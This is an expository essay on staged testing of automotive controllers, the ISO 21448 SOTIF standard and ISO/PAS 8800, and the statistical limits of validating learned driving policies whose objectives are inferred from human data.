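# Staged testing of learned controllers in the automotive industry and what it teaches about AI assurance

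## Test stages, learned controllers and inferred objectives

A modern car contains dozens of electronic control units, small computers that manage the engine, the brakes and, increasingly, part or all of the driving. Car makers test the controllers that run on them in increasingly realistic stages. Engineers begin with a full simulation, then bring in the real software, computer and car one after another before testing in traffic. They developed these stages for controllers written by hand to meet a specification. Neural networks now do some of the same work. For some of these networks, nobody wrote down even the goal, and a training procedure instead estimated it from what people did or said they preferred.

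### A controller and its loop

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an open road and keeps a gap to any slower car ahead. Many times a second, the controller observes, decides and acts. A radar measures the distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance is changing, and the controller chooses an acceleration and applies it through the engine or the brakes. This changes the gap, which affects the next observation.

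A simple rule for the deciding part sets a desired gap of 5 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel, which at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) comes to 50 metres. The rule then computes

acceleration = 0.1 × (actual gap − desired gap) + 0.5 × (speed of the car ahead − own speed).

If the gap is 40 metres and the car ahead is 2 metres per second slower, the result is −1 − 1 = −2 m/s², which is moderate braking. The numbers are illustrative, but many real cruise controls follow this pattern.

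Each action a controller takes changes what it observes next, so a test has to reproduce the whole loop. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, distinguishes closed-loop testing, where simulated objects respond to the system, from open-loop testing, where they do not. If engineers only replay a recorded drive, then however hard the controller brakes, the gap to the vehicle ahead changes just as it did in the recording, and they cannot learn whether the braking would have been enough.

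The regulation also defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, such as places, times of day, weather and types of road. The ODD for the cruise control might be motorway driving above 30 km/h without dense fog. A test result applies only to the conditions tested, so the ODD determines the range of conditions that testing needs to cover.

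### From model to road

In model-in-the-loop (MIL) testing, the rule and the car are both simulation models on an ordinary computer. Engineers make the simulated car ahead brake and check whether the gap settles or swings back and forth. A wrong sign in the formula shows up within minutes. The computer uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps many significant digits. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025), the results serve as reference values for the later test stages.

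Software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing replaces the model of the controller with executable code, while the car and the road remain simulated. The code often uses fixed-point arithmetic, as the car's processor will, so rounding can now erase a small correction to the gap. Although SIL tests run entirely in software, the same test input can give different outcomes. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that this can happen when tiny differences in arithmetic, event scheduling and timing build up.

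Some firms add a processor-in-the-loop step here, running the compiled code on the target chip to catch faults that the compiler introduced. Others build a virtual control unit, which emulates the chip and runs the production program before any hardware exists. *Toward Automated Virtual Electronic Control Unit (ECU) Twins* (2026) notes that designers of such replicas have to trade accurate timing against speed.

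Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing adds the real control unit. A simulator sends it the signals that the radar and wheel sensors would send, reads its commands, and updates the simulated car. Fathy, Filipi and colleagues stress in *Review of Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation and Its Prospects in the Automotive Area* that the physical and virtual parts must influence each other. The simulation therefore has to run in real time, finishing each step before the next is due. This limits how complicated the simulated car can be, so a HIL bench may use a cruder tyre model than the earlier desktop simulation. Engineers sometimes put the real brake hydraulics on the bench too, because hydraulics are hard to simulate both accurately and fast. The main benefit of HIL is that it tests timing. Earlier stages can easily miss a braking command that is correct but arrives 200 milliseconds late.

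In vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL) testing, a real car moves on a track or on rollers while its sensors or software receive simulated surroundings. Our cruise control can brake for a simulated car, but the real brakes take time to build up pressure. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 9 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) compares three kinds of simulation and ranks VIL as the most realistic in vehicle response, but also the slowest and most expensive. Mixed-reality testing is similar, but it inserts simulated objects into real sensor data.

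On a proving ground, a site closed to traffic, the sensors finally detect physical objects. The European regulation specifies a test of almost exactly the cruise control's task. The automated vehicle must follow a car, motorcycle or bicycle target on straight and curved road, and avoid a collision when the target brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more. At 6 m/s², a target travelling at 30 metres per second stops in 5 seconds and 75 metres. The objects may still be stand-ins, and *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) gives the example of a balloon car, which may look different to a sensor from a real or simulated car.

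Testing on public roads adds ordinary traffic. Drivers cut in, tailgate, or brake for no visible reason, and the test team cannot arrange or repeat these events.

| Stage | Real | Simulated or staged | Faults that typically first show | Time and danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL | Nothing | Controller, car, traffic | Wrong logic, unstable control | Often faster than real time; no danger |
| SIL | Control software | Computer, car, traffic | Coding errors, numerical precision | Often faster than real time, many runs in parallel; no danger |
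| HIL | Control unit, sometimes actuators | Rest of the car, traffic | Missed deadlines, late messages | Real time, one bench per run; little danger |
| VIL | Whole car in motion | Surroundings | Actuator delay, response of the real car | Real time, a car and a track or rollers; some danger |
| Proving ground | Car, sensors, road surface | Other road users, often dummies | Sensor noise, odd reflections | Set-up for every run; danger to staff |
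| Public road | Everything | Nothing | Other people's behaviour | Slow, since rare events come unasked; danger to the public |

The table simplifies how the stages work in practice. Steimle and colleagues point out that one SIL bench may offer both a simple and a detailed model of how the car moves, and that the simple one can be good enough for one test and useless for another. The name of a stage is therefore not enough to tell whether a result is valid. The names are also used in different ways. In the 2024 comparison of simulation modalities, "MIL" means sending a simulated car along a fixed path and feeding the images to the vision part of Openpilot, a driver-assistance program. That is an open-loop test by the Commission's definitions.

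*An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* reports that engineers at its industrial partners run test cases several times at every level. The later stages also check the earlier ones. In *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a white paper by eleven car makers and suppliers, HIL tests validate SIL, and proving-ground tests validate both. Some conditions are hard to test at any of these stages. The white paper's example is heavy fog, which a test team cannot reproduce on a proving ground and which a simulation with imperfect sensor models represents poorly.

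Firms accept simulation's drawbacks because there are too many possible cases to test on a track. Steimle and colleagues cite a calculation that found 10³¹ possible test cases for one set of driving scenarios, which a reduction method cut to 120 million. They caution that such figures rest on many assumptions. Still, at one minute per test on a single track, 120 million tests would take about 228 years. Simulated tests can also start before a prototype exists, and nobody gets hurt when they go wrong.

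### Where the stages came from

Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) simulation connects a real controller to a simulated environment. Fathy and colleagues trace the idea to flight trainers of about 1910, in which the controller was a human pilot. It spread in the car industry when microprocessors began to control engines and carmakers needed to test and tune the new control units. It was later used for transmissions, anti-lock brakes and stability control. *Hardware-in-the Loop Simulation as a Standard Approach* (1993) said that the technique "may become a standard tool", and *Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing of Vehicle Dynamics Controllers* (2005) called HIL benches indispensable for brake and stability controllers.

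Regulators have since built the sequence into their rules for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal for a global technical regulation that combines virtual, track and real-world testing with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. UN News (2026) reported that the new UN rules also require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, are credible, and to keep monitoring the vehicles after release.

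Engineers place the stages on the V-model, a V-shaped diagram of development. They start at the top of the left arm with the requirements for the whole car, break these into requirements for systems and then components, and write code at the bottom. They then assemble the parts up the right arm, testing each level against the requirements opposite it. MIL belongs to the left arm because it checks a design before any code exists. SIL sits near the bottom, HIL is partway up the right arm, where software and hardware come together, and tests of the whole car are at the top.

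Machine learning does not fit this scheme well. Wood and colleagues observe that engineers cannot decompose a machine-learned component and have to test it as a whole. A hand-written cruise control has a function that computes the desired gap, with its own requirement and matching test, whereas a neural network has several million weights and no requirement for any of them. This leaves little to test at the lower stages of the right arm, where tests are cheapest and faults are easiest to locate.

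### What a test compares

Outsiders often use "verification" and "validation" interchangeably, but here verification checks whether the controller meets its specification, and validation checks whether it is fit for real use. A cruise control might keep its specified 1.5-second gap perfectly, and so pass verification, yet fail validation because other drivers keep cutting into the gap. Wood and colleagues explain that verification alone is not enough for automated driving because nobody can foresee every combination of sun angle and pedestrian clothing and write a requirement for each. Such hazards arise without any fault in the system, and a separate standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers them.

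Either kind of test needs a test oracle, the rule for deciding whether the observed behaviour was acceptable. Steimle and colleagues define a test case as a scenario and at least one evaluation criterion, and the criterion is the oracle. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives one such criterion, that the engine speed must not exceed the demanded value by more than 10 per cent for longer than 500 milliseconds when the signals from the accelerator pedal or the throttle are implausible. A computer can apply this criterion to thousands of HIL recordings without human judgement.

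A tester can use this kind of oracle without knowing how the controller works internally. *Model-based Fault Classification for Automotive Software* (2022) describes a case in which testers have no access to the development model and check recorded messages against a specification that lists states, transitions, timing and message contents. A neural network's opacity is therefore not in itself a new problem for HIL testing, though a missing specification would be.

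### Where a policy comes from

A policy is a function from the current situation to the next action. The cruise-control formula above is a policy, and an engineer can read it, dispute the 1.5-second value and change it.

Engineers can instead write a reward function, which gives every moment of driving a score, and let a program find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. This is reinforcement learning. For the cruise control, the score might fall with the square of the gap error and with the square of the acceleration, so that the car keeps its distance without jerking. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest expected total

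V = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy that results may be unreadable, but the objective is on paper.

Writing that objective is harder than it looks. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a motorway. A reward of +1 for reducing the speed difference to the neighbouring car, and −1 for increasing it, captures one part of a good merge. Keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind takes more terms and more tuning.

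Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from recordings of people who do the task well and estimates the reward function under which their behaviour would be close to optimal. In a common version, the engineer supplies a list of features, such as gap, relative speed and jerk, and the program finds the weight of each. Arora and Doshi report that researchers have used IRL to learn an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, and then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the result to fly advanced manoeuvres. Preference learning infers a reward from judgements instead of demonstrations. People watch two drives and say which they prefer, and the program fits a reward function that scores the preferred drives higher. Both methods infer the objective, so it is an estimate. Arora and Doshi note that many different reward functions can explain the same recordings.

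Suppose that a car maker infers the objective of its cruise control from a year of motorway recordings, and that the trained policy keeps a gap of 1.1 seconds. SIL will confirm that the code computes what the network computes, HIL that the commands arrive on time, and VIL that the brakes carry them out. The braking test on the proving ground remains valid, because a regulator set its pass mark independently of the recordings. But no stage has an oracle for whether those drivers wanted a gap of 1.1 seconds or dense traffic forced it on them. The nearest thing to a specification is the estimated reward, and a policy that faithfully maximises a mistaken estimate would pass every test against it. Since staged testing compares behaviour with a specification, how much of its evidence remains valid when the specification is itself an estimate, and what could replace the rest?

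## How the SOTIF standard treats unknown hazardous scenarios

The car industry already has a standard, ISO 21448, for controllers that are dangerous even when they work exactly as designed. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has no fault but is inadequate for some situations. The standard is evidence of what engineers agreed to require of one another, but judging whether cars developed this way are safe requires their safety records on the road.

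### Why ISO 26262 was not enough

The older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that harm could occur, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. The rating determines how strictly they must develop the part. Hazards at the bottom of the scale are labelled "QM", for quality management, and receive no safety level.

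ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) points out that the procedure assumes the intended function is itself safe. That assumption is less reasonable for a function that has to interpret its surroundings. The radar of an automatic emergency braking system can be free of faults and still pick up a strong echo from a manhole cover, causing the car to brake hard in moving traffic. A fault analysis would miss this hazard because no component failed.

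*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road beside a motorway for the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane. Under ISO 26262, the hazard was rated QM (quality management) because the driver remains responsible for the car. ISO 21448 requires further work on a hazard that could injure someone and that people cannot generally control, so the same event called for an assessment of the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures.

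Work on ISO 21448 began in 2016, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023). ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) was a publicly available specification (PAS), a preliminary kind of standard. ISO intended the PAS mainly for emergency systems and for driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2, where a human supervises. The full standard, published in June 2022, covers every level of automation, revises the definitions and adds a clause on the period after release.

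ISO lists the 2022 edition as published but "to be revised", and has withdrawn the 2019 text. Work on a second edition began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. ISO opened a study of a working draft on 3 July 2026. The listed scope is still identical to that of the 2022 edition.

Compliance with ISO 21448 is voluntary, but regulators rely on it. Putze and colleagues note that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, requires assessors to be competent in the standard. A German regulation on autonomous vehicles accepts compliance as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

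### Insufficiencies, triggers and the four areas

A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that can contribute to hazardous behaviour without any fault. A triggering condition is the circumstance that activates it. For example, a camera's inability to see into low sun is a functional insufficiency that is always present, and driving towards the sunset is a triggering condition.

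Putze and colleagues illustrate the terms with plates of ice on the roof of a truck. An automated car behind the truck observes the truck's load poorly, so it does not increase its distance. This is a limit of performance, and ice lying on the truck triggers it. The car's designers also specified an evasive manoeuvre that is inadequate for falling loads. This is a gap in the specification, which is triggered when the ice slides off.

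ISO sorts scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether the system would behave hazardously in them. The 2019 text has "unsafe" where the 2022 edition has "hazardous".

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A scenario changes area as engineers discover and address it. The first time a test car brakes for a manhole cover, that scenario moves from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous). Once engineers have improved the function, or restricted its use so the problem cannot arise, the scenario moves to area 1 (known and not hazardous). Development should therefore shrink areas 2 and 3 and enlarge area 1. Area 4 (unknown and not hazardous) needs no work.

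Engineers can test hazardous scenarios one at a time only if they know about them. For unknown hazardous scenarios, which the standard calls area 3, ISO's 2019 goal was to minimise the area "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort".

### The cycle, applied to emergency braking

Engineers first describe the function's goals, the situations in which it is active, its sensors and their known limits, and what it requires of the driver. In the running example in ISO's 2019 text, a radar measures the distance to the obstacle ahead, and the car brakes if a collision is imminent. The engineers update this description each time they repeat the cycle.

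The next step is to identify hazards by their consequences, leaving causes for later. For example, unwanted braking in heavy suburban traffic could lead to a rear-end collision. This hazard stays on the list because the driver of the braking car cannot prevent the collision, and the driver behind can do so only if the cars are far enough apart.

The engineers then set acceptance criteria for the residual risk. One principle that ISO offers, GAMAB (a French abbreviation), is that a new system should be at least as good overall as comparable existing ones, so a manufacturer may release a system that increases one risk if it reduces others enough to compensate. Another, ALARP, requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it further. The engineers use the acceptance criteria to derive a validation target, such as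 a number of kilometres to drive with at most a certain number of false alarms.

Engineers look for triggering conditions in two ways. They start from a sensor's known limits and look for situations that would expose them, and they start from weather, roads and foreseeable misuse and look for limits these might expose. For the braking radar, they find manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans. ISO's other examples include heavy woollen coats, which affect ultrasonic sensors, and a trick painting of a child on the road, which is meant to slow drivers down but can fool a camera. If one particular structure always makes a car brake excessively, ISO treats that as unacceptable, even if the fleet rarely encounters the structure and the average rate of excessive braking is low.

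When a risk is too high, the engineers modify or restrict the function. They can add a different type of sensor, switch the function off in certain conditions or hand control to the driver. In ISO's emergency braking example, they limit the strength or duration of the braking so that a false alarm does less damage, though this may also weaken braking in a real emergency. The limit then becomes part of the intended function, and if a software fault later disables it, ISO 26262 covers that fault.

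Verification covers the known hazardous scenarios, using the test stages from MIL to the vehicle. In the example, engineers check manhole covers and drinks cans on a track, in simulation or during a long drive. They eliminate every known false alarm except the reaction to a moving drinks can. They accept that one on the assumption that a moving can seldom appears in front of a car, although the example gives no figure for how often this happens.

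The developers then validate the system against unknown scenarios, and reviewers decide whether to accept it for release. Under the 2019 criteria, they can accept it fully only if testing revealed no unintended behaviour that could become hazardous. If testing did reveal such behaviour, they can accept the system on the condition that the developers show by a set date that the risk is not unreasonable. Otherwise they reject it. The 2022 edition adds monitoring in operation, so that what customers' cars encounter can restart the cycle.

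### Looking for hazards that nobody has listed

ISO's 2019 text lists twelve methods for estimating the residual risk from real-life situations, and *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, counts sixteen in the standard. Several disturb the system at random. Engineers run randomised cases in the loop, add noise to signals, flip camera images or insert ghost targets into radar data. Others rely on long drives and fleets of test cars. The rest draw on experience and analysis. They consider corner cases (rare or unusual conditions), worst cases and problems from the field, or compare the system with existing ones.

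These methods differ in how well they can find hazards that engineers don't already suspect. ISO derives its randomised in-the-loop tests from technical analysis and "error guessing", and a simulation that contains no drinks cans cannot show that a can triggers a false alarm. Driving on real roads can expose hazards that nobody thought to simulate, but rare events take a long time to appear.

An annex on perception systems therefore suggests ways to encounter more unknown scenarios per kilometre. Test teams can drive at dusk, over metal bridges, past snowploughs and on roads with salty spray. They can visit Las Vegas at night for its confusing lights, or Seoul in rush hour. They can also make the function more sensitive than the production version, so that it reacts to less imminent collisions and near-errors show up more often. So that people drive naturally, ISO also suggests telling them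 that they are testing the sound system.

Before testing starts, the developer has to set the target, the relative weight of real and simulated driving, and the kinds of behaviour that reset the distance counter. The reset rule matters because, according to ISO, restoring the same confidence after a failure early in the programme may take more driving than starting again from zero.

### From accident statistics to a target mileage

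The 2019 text works out one target in detail, for false alarms in emergency braking. Engineers first separate hardware and software faults, which ISO 26262 covers, from wrong decisions by a system that has no such faults. They then describe each decision with three quantities: the probability that an object is there, the probability of hitting it, and the time left before impact. The car brakes when both probabilities exceed their thresholds and the time falls below its threshold. A false alarm occurs when something harmless meets all three conditions.

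A simulation then estimates the share of false alarms that end in a collision at each speed. Two cars travel one behind the other at the same speed, and the leading car brakes for no reason at up to 0.9 g, close to the hardest stop that tyres allow on a dry road. The simulation runs many times, each time drawing the distance between the cars and the following driver's reaction time from known distributions. The function works only between 5 and 80 km/h and may reduce the speed by no more than 50 km/h, and these restrictions affect the result.

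The benchmark is the average distance between rear-end collisions, calculated by dividing the distance all cars cover in a year by the number of such collisions. ISO reasons that the public already accepts this collision rate, so emergency braking must not expose people to a higher one. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers cover 10 million kilometres per rear-end collision and that one false alarm in ten causes a collision. The system may then produce at most one false alarm per million kilometres, before any safety margin. Demonstrating this rate with high statistical confidence takes more than a million kilometres of driving.

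Finally, the engineers decide where and when to collect those kilometres. ISO's sample plan has half the driving in daylight, 35 per cent at night and 15 per cent at dusk, with set shares for rain, fog and snow.

In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) examine the 2022 version of the example, which compares false alarms directly with rear-end collisions caused by humans. With the invented figures, that benchmark alone would require 10 million kilometres between false alarms instead of one million. They consider the benchmark conservative in one respect, because not every false alarm causes a crash, but too generous in another, because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision, which leaves fewer prevented crashes to offset the ones it causes.

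The target covers only unnecessary braking. A system that never braked would meet even the strictest version, so engineers need a separate target for missed obstacles.

### Gaps in the specification, and machine learning

An insufficiency of specification is harder to spot than a false alarm, because the car does what its designers wrote down. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft of the current standard, gives two examples: a driving function that does not keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, and a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because nobody specified them. It adds that such an insufficiency can be unknown at a given point in the system's life. The definition would cover a cruise control that keeps a gap of 1.1 seconds if that gap proved dangerous, but not if it were safe and simply not what drivers wanted.

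The 2019 text has a short annex on machine learning that treats training as a process that can introduce systematic faults. Engineers collect data on test tracks, in simulation and on the road. People label the cars, motorcycles and road edges, and others may check the labels. After training, the network has to perform acceptably on the training data and then on a separately collected and labelled set, because it may have learned coincidences in the training data. ISO also recommends analysing the training process for sources of bias, such as missing routes, drivers or driving conditions.

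The 2022 edition of the SOTIF standard explicitly covers the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms and has an annex on machine learning. The annex's guidance suits perception, where people can usually agree on the correct label for an object, such as a motorcycle. It has no equivalent guidance for a network that decides how to drive, because there may be no correct label for what the network should do.

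ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both older standards to the parts of a car that use AI. It also applies to systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance but does not interpret traffic. It adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a life cycle for datasets, a method for deriving safety requirements for AI components, and guidance on arguing that such a component is safe. It leaves hazard analysis to the older standards. It also sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because, according to ISO, the uses of AI are too varied and the technology changes too quickly. Each project therefore has to build its own argument that its risk is acceptably low.

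Abbaspour and colleagues show how a team might derive requirements for their hands-off feature. They start from a general demand that the car use several kinds of sensing to confirm that it is inside its operational design domain (ODD), and derive more specific requirements from it. The software may misjudge its location no more than once in ten hours, and the car must begin alerting the driver and slowing down within 100 milliseconds if the software's confidence falls below 0.80. Their example of an overall target is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, ten hours of driving is 1,000 kilometres, so a car that misjudges its location at the maximum permitted rate meets this target only if at most one misjudgement in a thousand leads to an undesired event. They present the requirements as a proof of concept, and would tighten them if tests showed too much risk.

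ISO/PAS 8800 is already due for replacement. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and has since registered a planned series. One part will set general requirements, and later parts will cover specific methods such as machine learning. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* lists another ISO project, which began in June 2026, on how to measure whether AI systems in road vehicles are safe.

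### How well the approach stands up to criticism

Nobody can measure area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* found no method or metric in the standard for the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability. Any count would also depend on how finely one divides traffic into scenarios, since a car cutting in at 80 km/h and another at 81 km/h could be one scenario or two. The count would not measure the danger, either. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that in the standard's 2022 edition the size of an area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk.

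Engineers don't need to know how many unknown hazardous scenarios there are if they know how often the car behaves hazardously per kilometre. They can estimate that rate from a long drive through representative traffic without listing the scenarios, and the 2022 edition of the standard relies on this kind of statistical testing for unknown hazards. However, Betschinske and colleagues report that the calculation used to set test distances for driver assistance gives infeasible distances at higher levels of automation. They reviewed ways of reducing the effort and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace field testing. Statistical testing is therefore well suited to emergency braking but much less suited to a car that drives itself.

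Measurement also needs clear terms, and Putze and colleagues found the 2022 definitions circular. The standard uses "hazardous behaviour" to define hazards, triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies, but never defines the term itself. Putze and colleagues propose defining harm first, as injury to people, then a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. These definitions are simple enough for the next edition to adopt.

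Another complaint is that "acceptable effort" is open to interpretation, so a firm behind schedule could decide that a modest effort is enough. In the 2019 text, only the objectives are binding. The methods are suggestions, and the developer chooses the target and the split between real and simulated driving. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, an automotive standards association's assessment of a draft of the 2022 edition, found no details on how to combine simulation with proving-ground tests and real driving, although it considered this combination crucial.

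The developer's freedom has limits. It has to choose its target before testing and justify it, often from accident statistics that it does not control. Where type approval depends on the standard, outside assessors examine the result. The goal also became firmer, because it now ties the effort to a result. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, the 2022 edition requires developers to bring the probability of hazardous behaviour in unknown scenarios down to an acceptable level through an "adequate" strategy, though they can still argue over what is adequate.

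A firm may complete every step and still have a poor safety argument. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) warn in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that collecting the documents that standards require does not make a case for safety. Teams that write the argument last tend to build it around whatever evidence they already have.

The most serious criticism of the cycle, when applied to learned controllers, is that it starts from a description of the intended function. Loba and colleagues describe traffic as an open context, which nobody can fully specify at design time. ISO's standard allows for gaps in the specification, including unknown ones, which engineers fill as they repeat the cycle. Engineers can also recognise some failures without any specification, since a rear-end collision is harmful whatever the designers wrote.

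This approach works when engineers who find a gap can say how to fill it. An objective inferred from human behaviour has no visible gaps, because the estimated reward gives every situation a score, even if the score is wrong. Validation would expose a wrong score only if it led to hazardous driving.

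## How much testing can say about failures not yet seen

The SOTIF standard relies on statistical testing for unknown hazards. This testing takes longer the rarer the hazardous behaviour has to be, and for fatal crashes it requires driving enormous distances.

### Driving without a failure

Suppose that a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it covers n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−pn). Testers who want to show that the car is better than a benchmark rate p must drive until a car exactly as bad as the benchmark would have had only a small chance, 1 − C, of a clean record. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C gives

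n = −ln(1 − C) / p,

where C is the confidence level. At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the testers need three times the average distance between failures at the benchmark rate. An emergency brake that may produce at most one false alarm per million kilometres has to cover three million kilometres without any.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries and crashes are much more common, so showing that the cars match the human rates takes only 3.9 million failure-free miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. Fleet testing before a car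 goes on sale can therefore provide some evidence about crashes and injuries, but very little about deaths.

A 95 per cent confidence level means that a car no better than the benchmark would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of failing during the test. It does not mean that the car has a 95 per cent chance of being safer than a human driver.

The figure of 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. By the same reasoning, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles. If a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, testers need 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it. The same hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive that far. If the car is only 5 per cent safer, testers need 215 billion miles.

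### What the formula takes for granted

Trips are not statistically independent if a fleet keeps driving the same commute, since the thousandth trip adds little information to the first hundred. They are also not independent when one event affects many cars. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights could cause the same mistake at fifty junctions.

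*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated, observing some failures can, surprisingly, allow confidence in a bound to grow towards certainty. A likely reason is that an unbroken run of successes may only mean that the tests resemble each other, while scattered failures suggest that they differ.

The roads must also stay the same. Miles on dry motorways in Arizona do not count towards a claim about Norwegian winters. The car must stay the same too, which is the hardest condition to meet during development because, strictly, every software update resets the count to zero. The hundred-car fleet drives about 1.8 million miles a month, so a firm that retrains its network monthly would never collect more than that on one version.

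Engineers who change one line of a hand-written controller can often show which behaviour the change affects, and argue that earlier test miles still count as evidence about the rest. This argument is much weaker for a retrained network, because retraining can change every weight.

### The same problem before self-driving cars

Safety engineers faced this arithmetic decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their work began with requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some safety-critical systems. Demonstrating that rate at 95 per cent confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The death rate for human drivers at 25 miles per hour is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so demonstrating that a system matches it takes about 1/270 as many failure-free hours.

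*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, examined two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, but the paper showed that these models still need too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system fails only if the versions fail together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, they fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if one version's failure comes with a 1 per cent chance that the other fails on the same difficult input, they fail together once in ten million hours. Assuming independence therefore changes the estimate by a factor of a thousand, and that assumption is as hard to test as the original claim. Two neural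 networks trained on the same recordings are unlikely to fail independently.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concludes that combining such models with testing and evidence of good engineering practice supports stronger claims than testing alone. However, these claims are still not strong enough for the most demanding requirements.

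### Starting from what engineers already believe

Developers have some reason to think a car is safe before they put it on the road. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses this belief as a probability distribution over failure rates and updates it with the test results. But a complete distribution contains details that nobody can justify, and those details can determine the result when testing produces few or no failures.

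*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car meets an engineering goal. The assessor then finds the least favourable distribution consistent with that statement and uses the result it gives.

Suppose that the goal, ε, is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, or 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, and that the claim is only that the car is at least as safe as a human. In the least favourable case, there is a 90 per cent chance that the car barely meets the goal and a 10 per cent chance that it is very slightly worse than a human. The odds are 9 to 1 before testing, and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. Each failure-free mile multiplies them by about e^(p − ε),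 so the required distance is

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence that the goal has been met needs 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure.

CBI is an improvement for a car whose safety depends partly on a simple, verifiable subsystem, such as one that stops the car when the main software fails, because evidence about that subsystem can justify the initial confidence. For a learned controller on its own, the reduction in test driving is less convincing. An assessor who starts with 95 per cent confidence needs no test driving at all under the same formula, so the result depends on the argument for the starting figure. Failure-free driving also cannot support a claim stronger than the original goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about anything better.

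The method can count a car's driving record as partial evidence for an updated version. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that is updated after driving 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99 per cent certainty, it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent, about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had direct grounds for confidence in the old version but knows only that the new one is probably no worse.

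Past a certain point, more failure-free miles on the old version increase the distance the new one must cover. A very long record without failures suggests that the old version was extremely safe, so changes could easily make it less safe.

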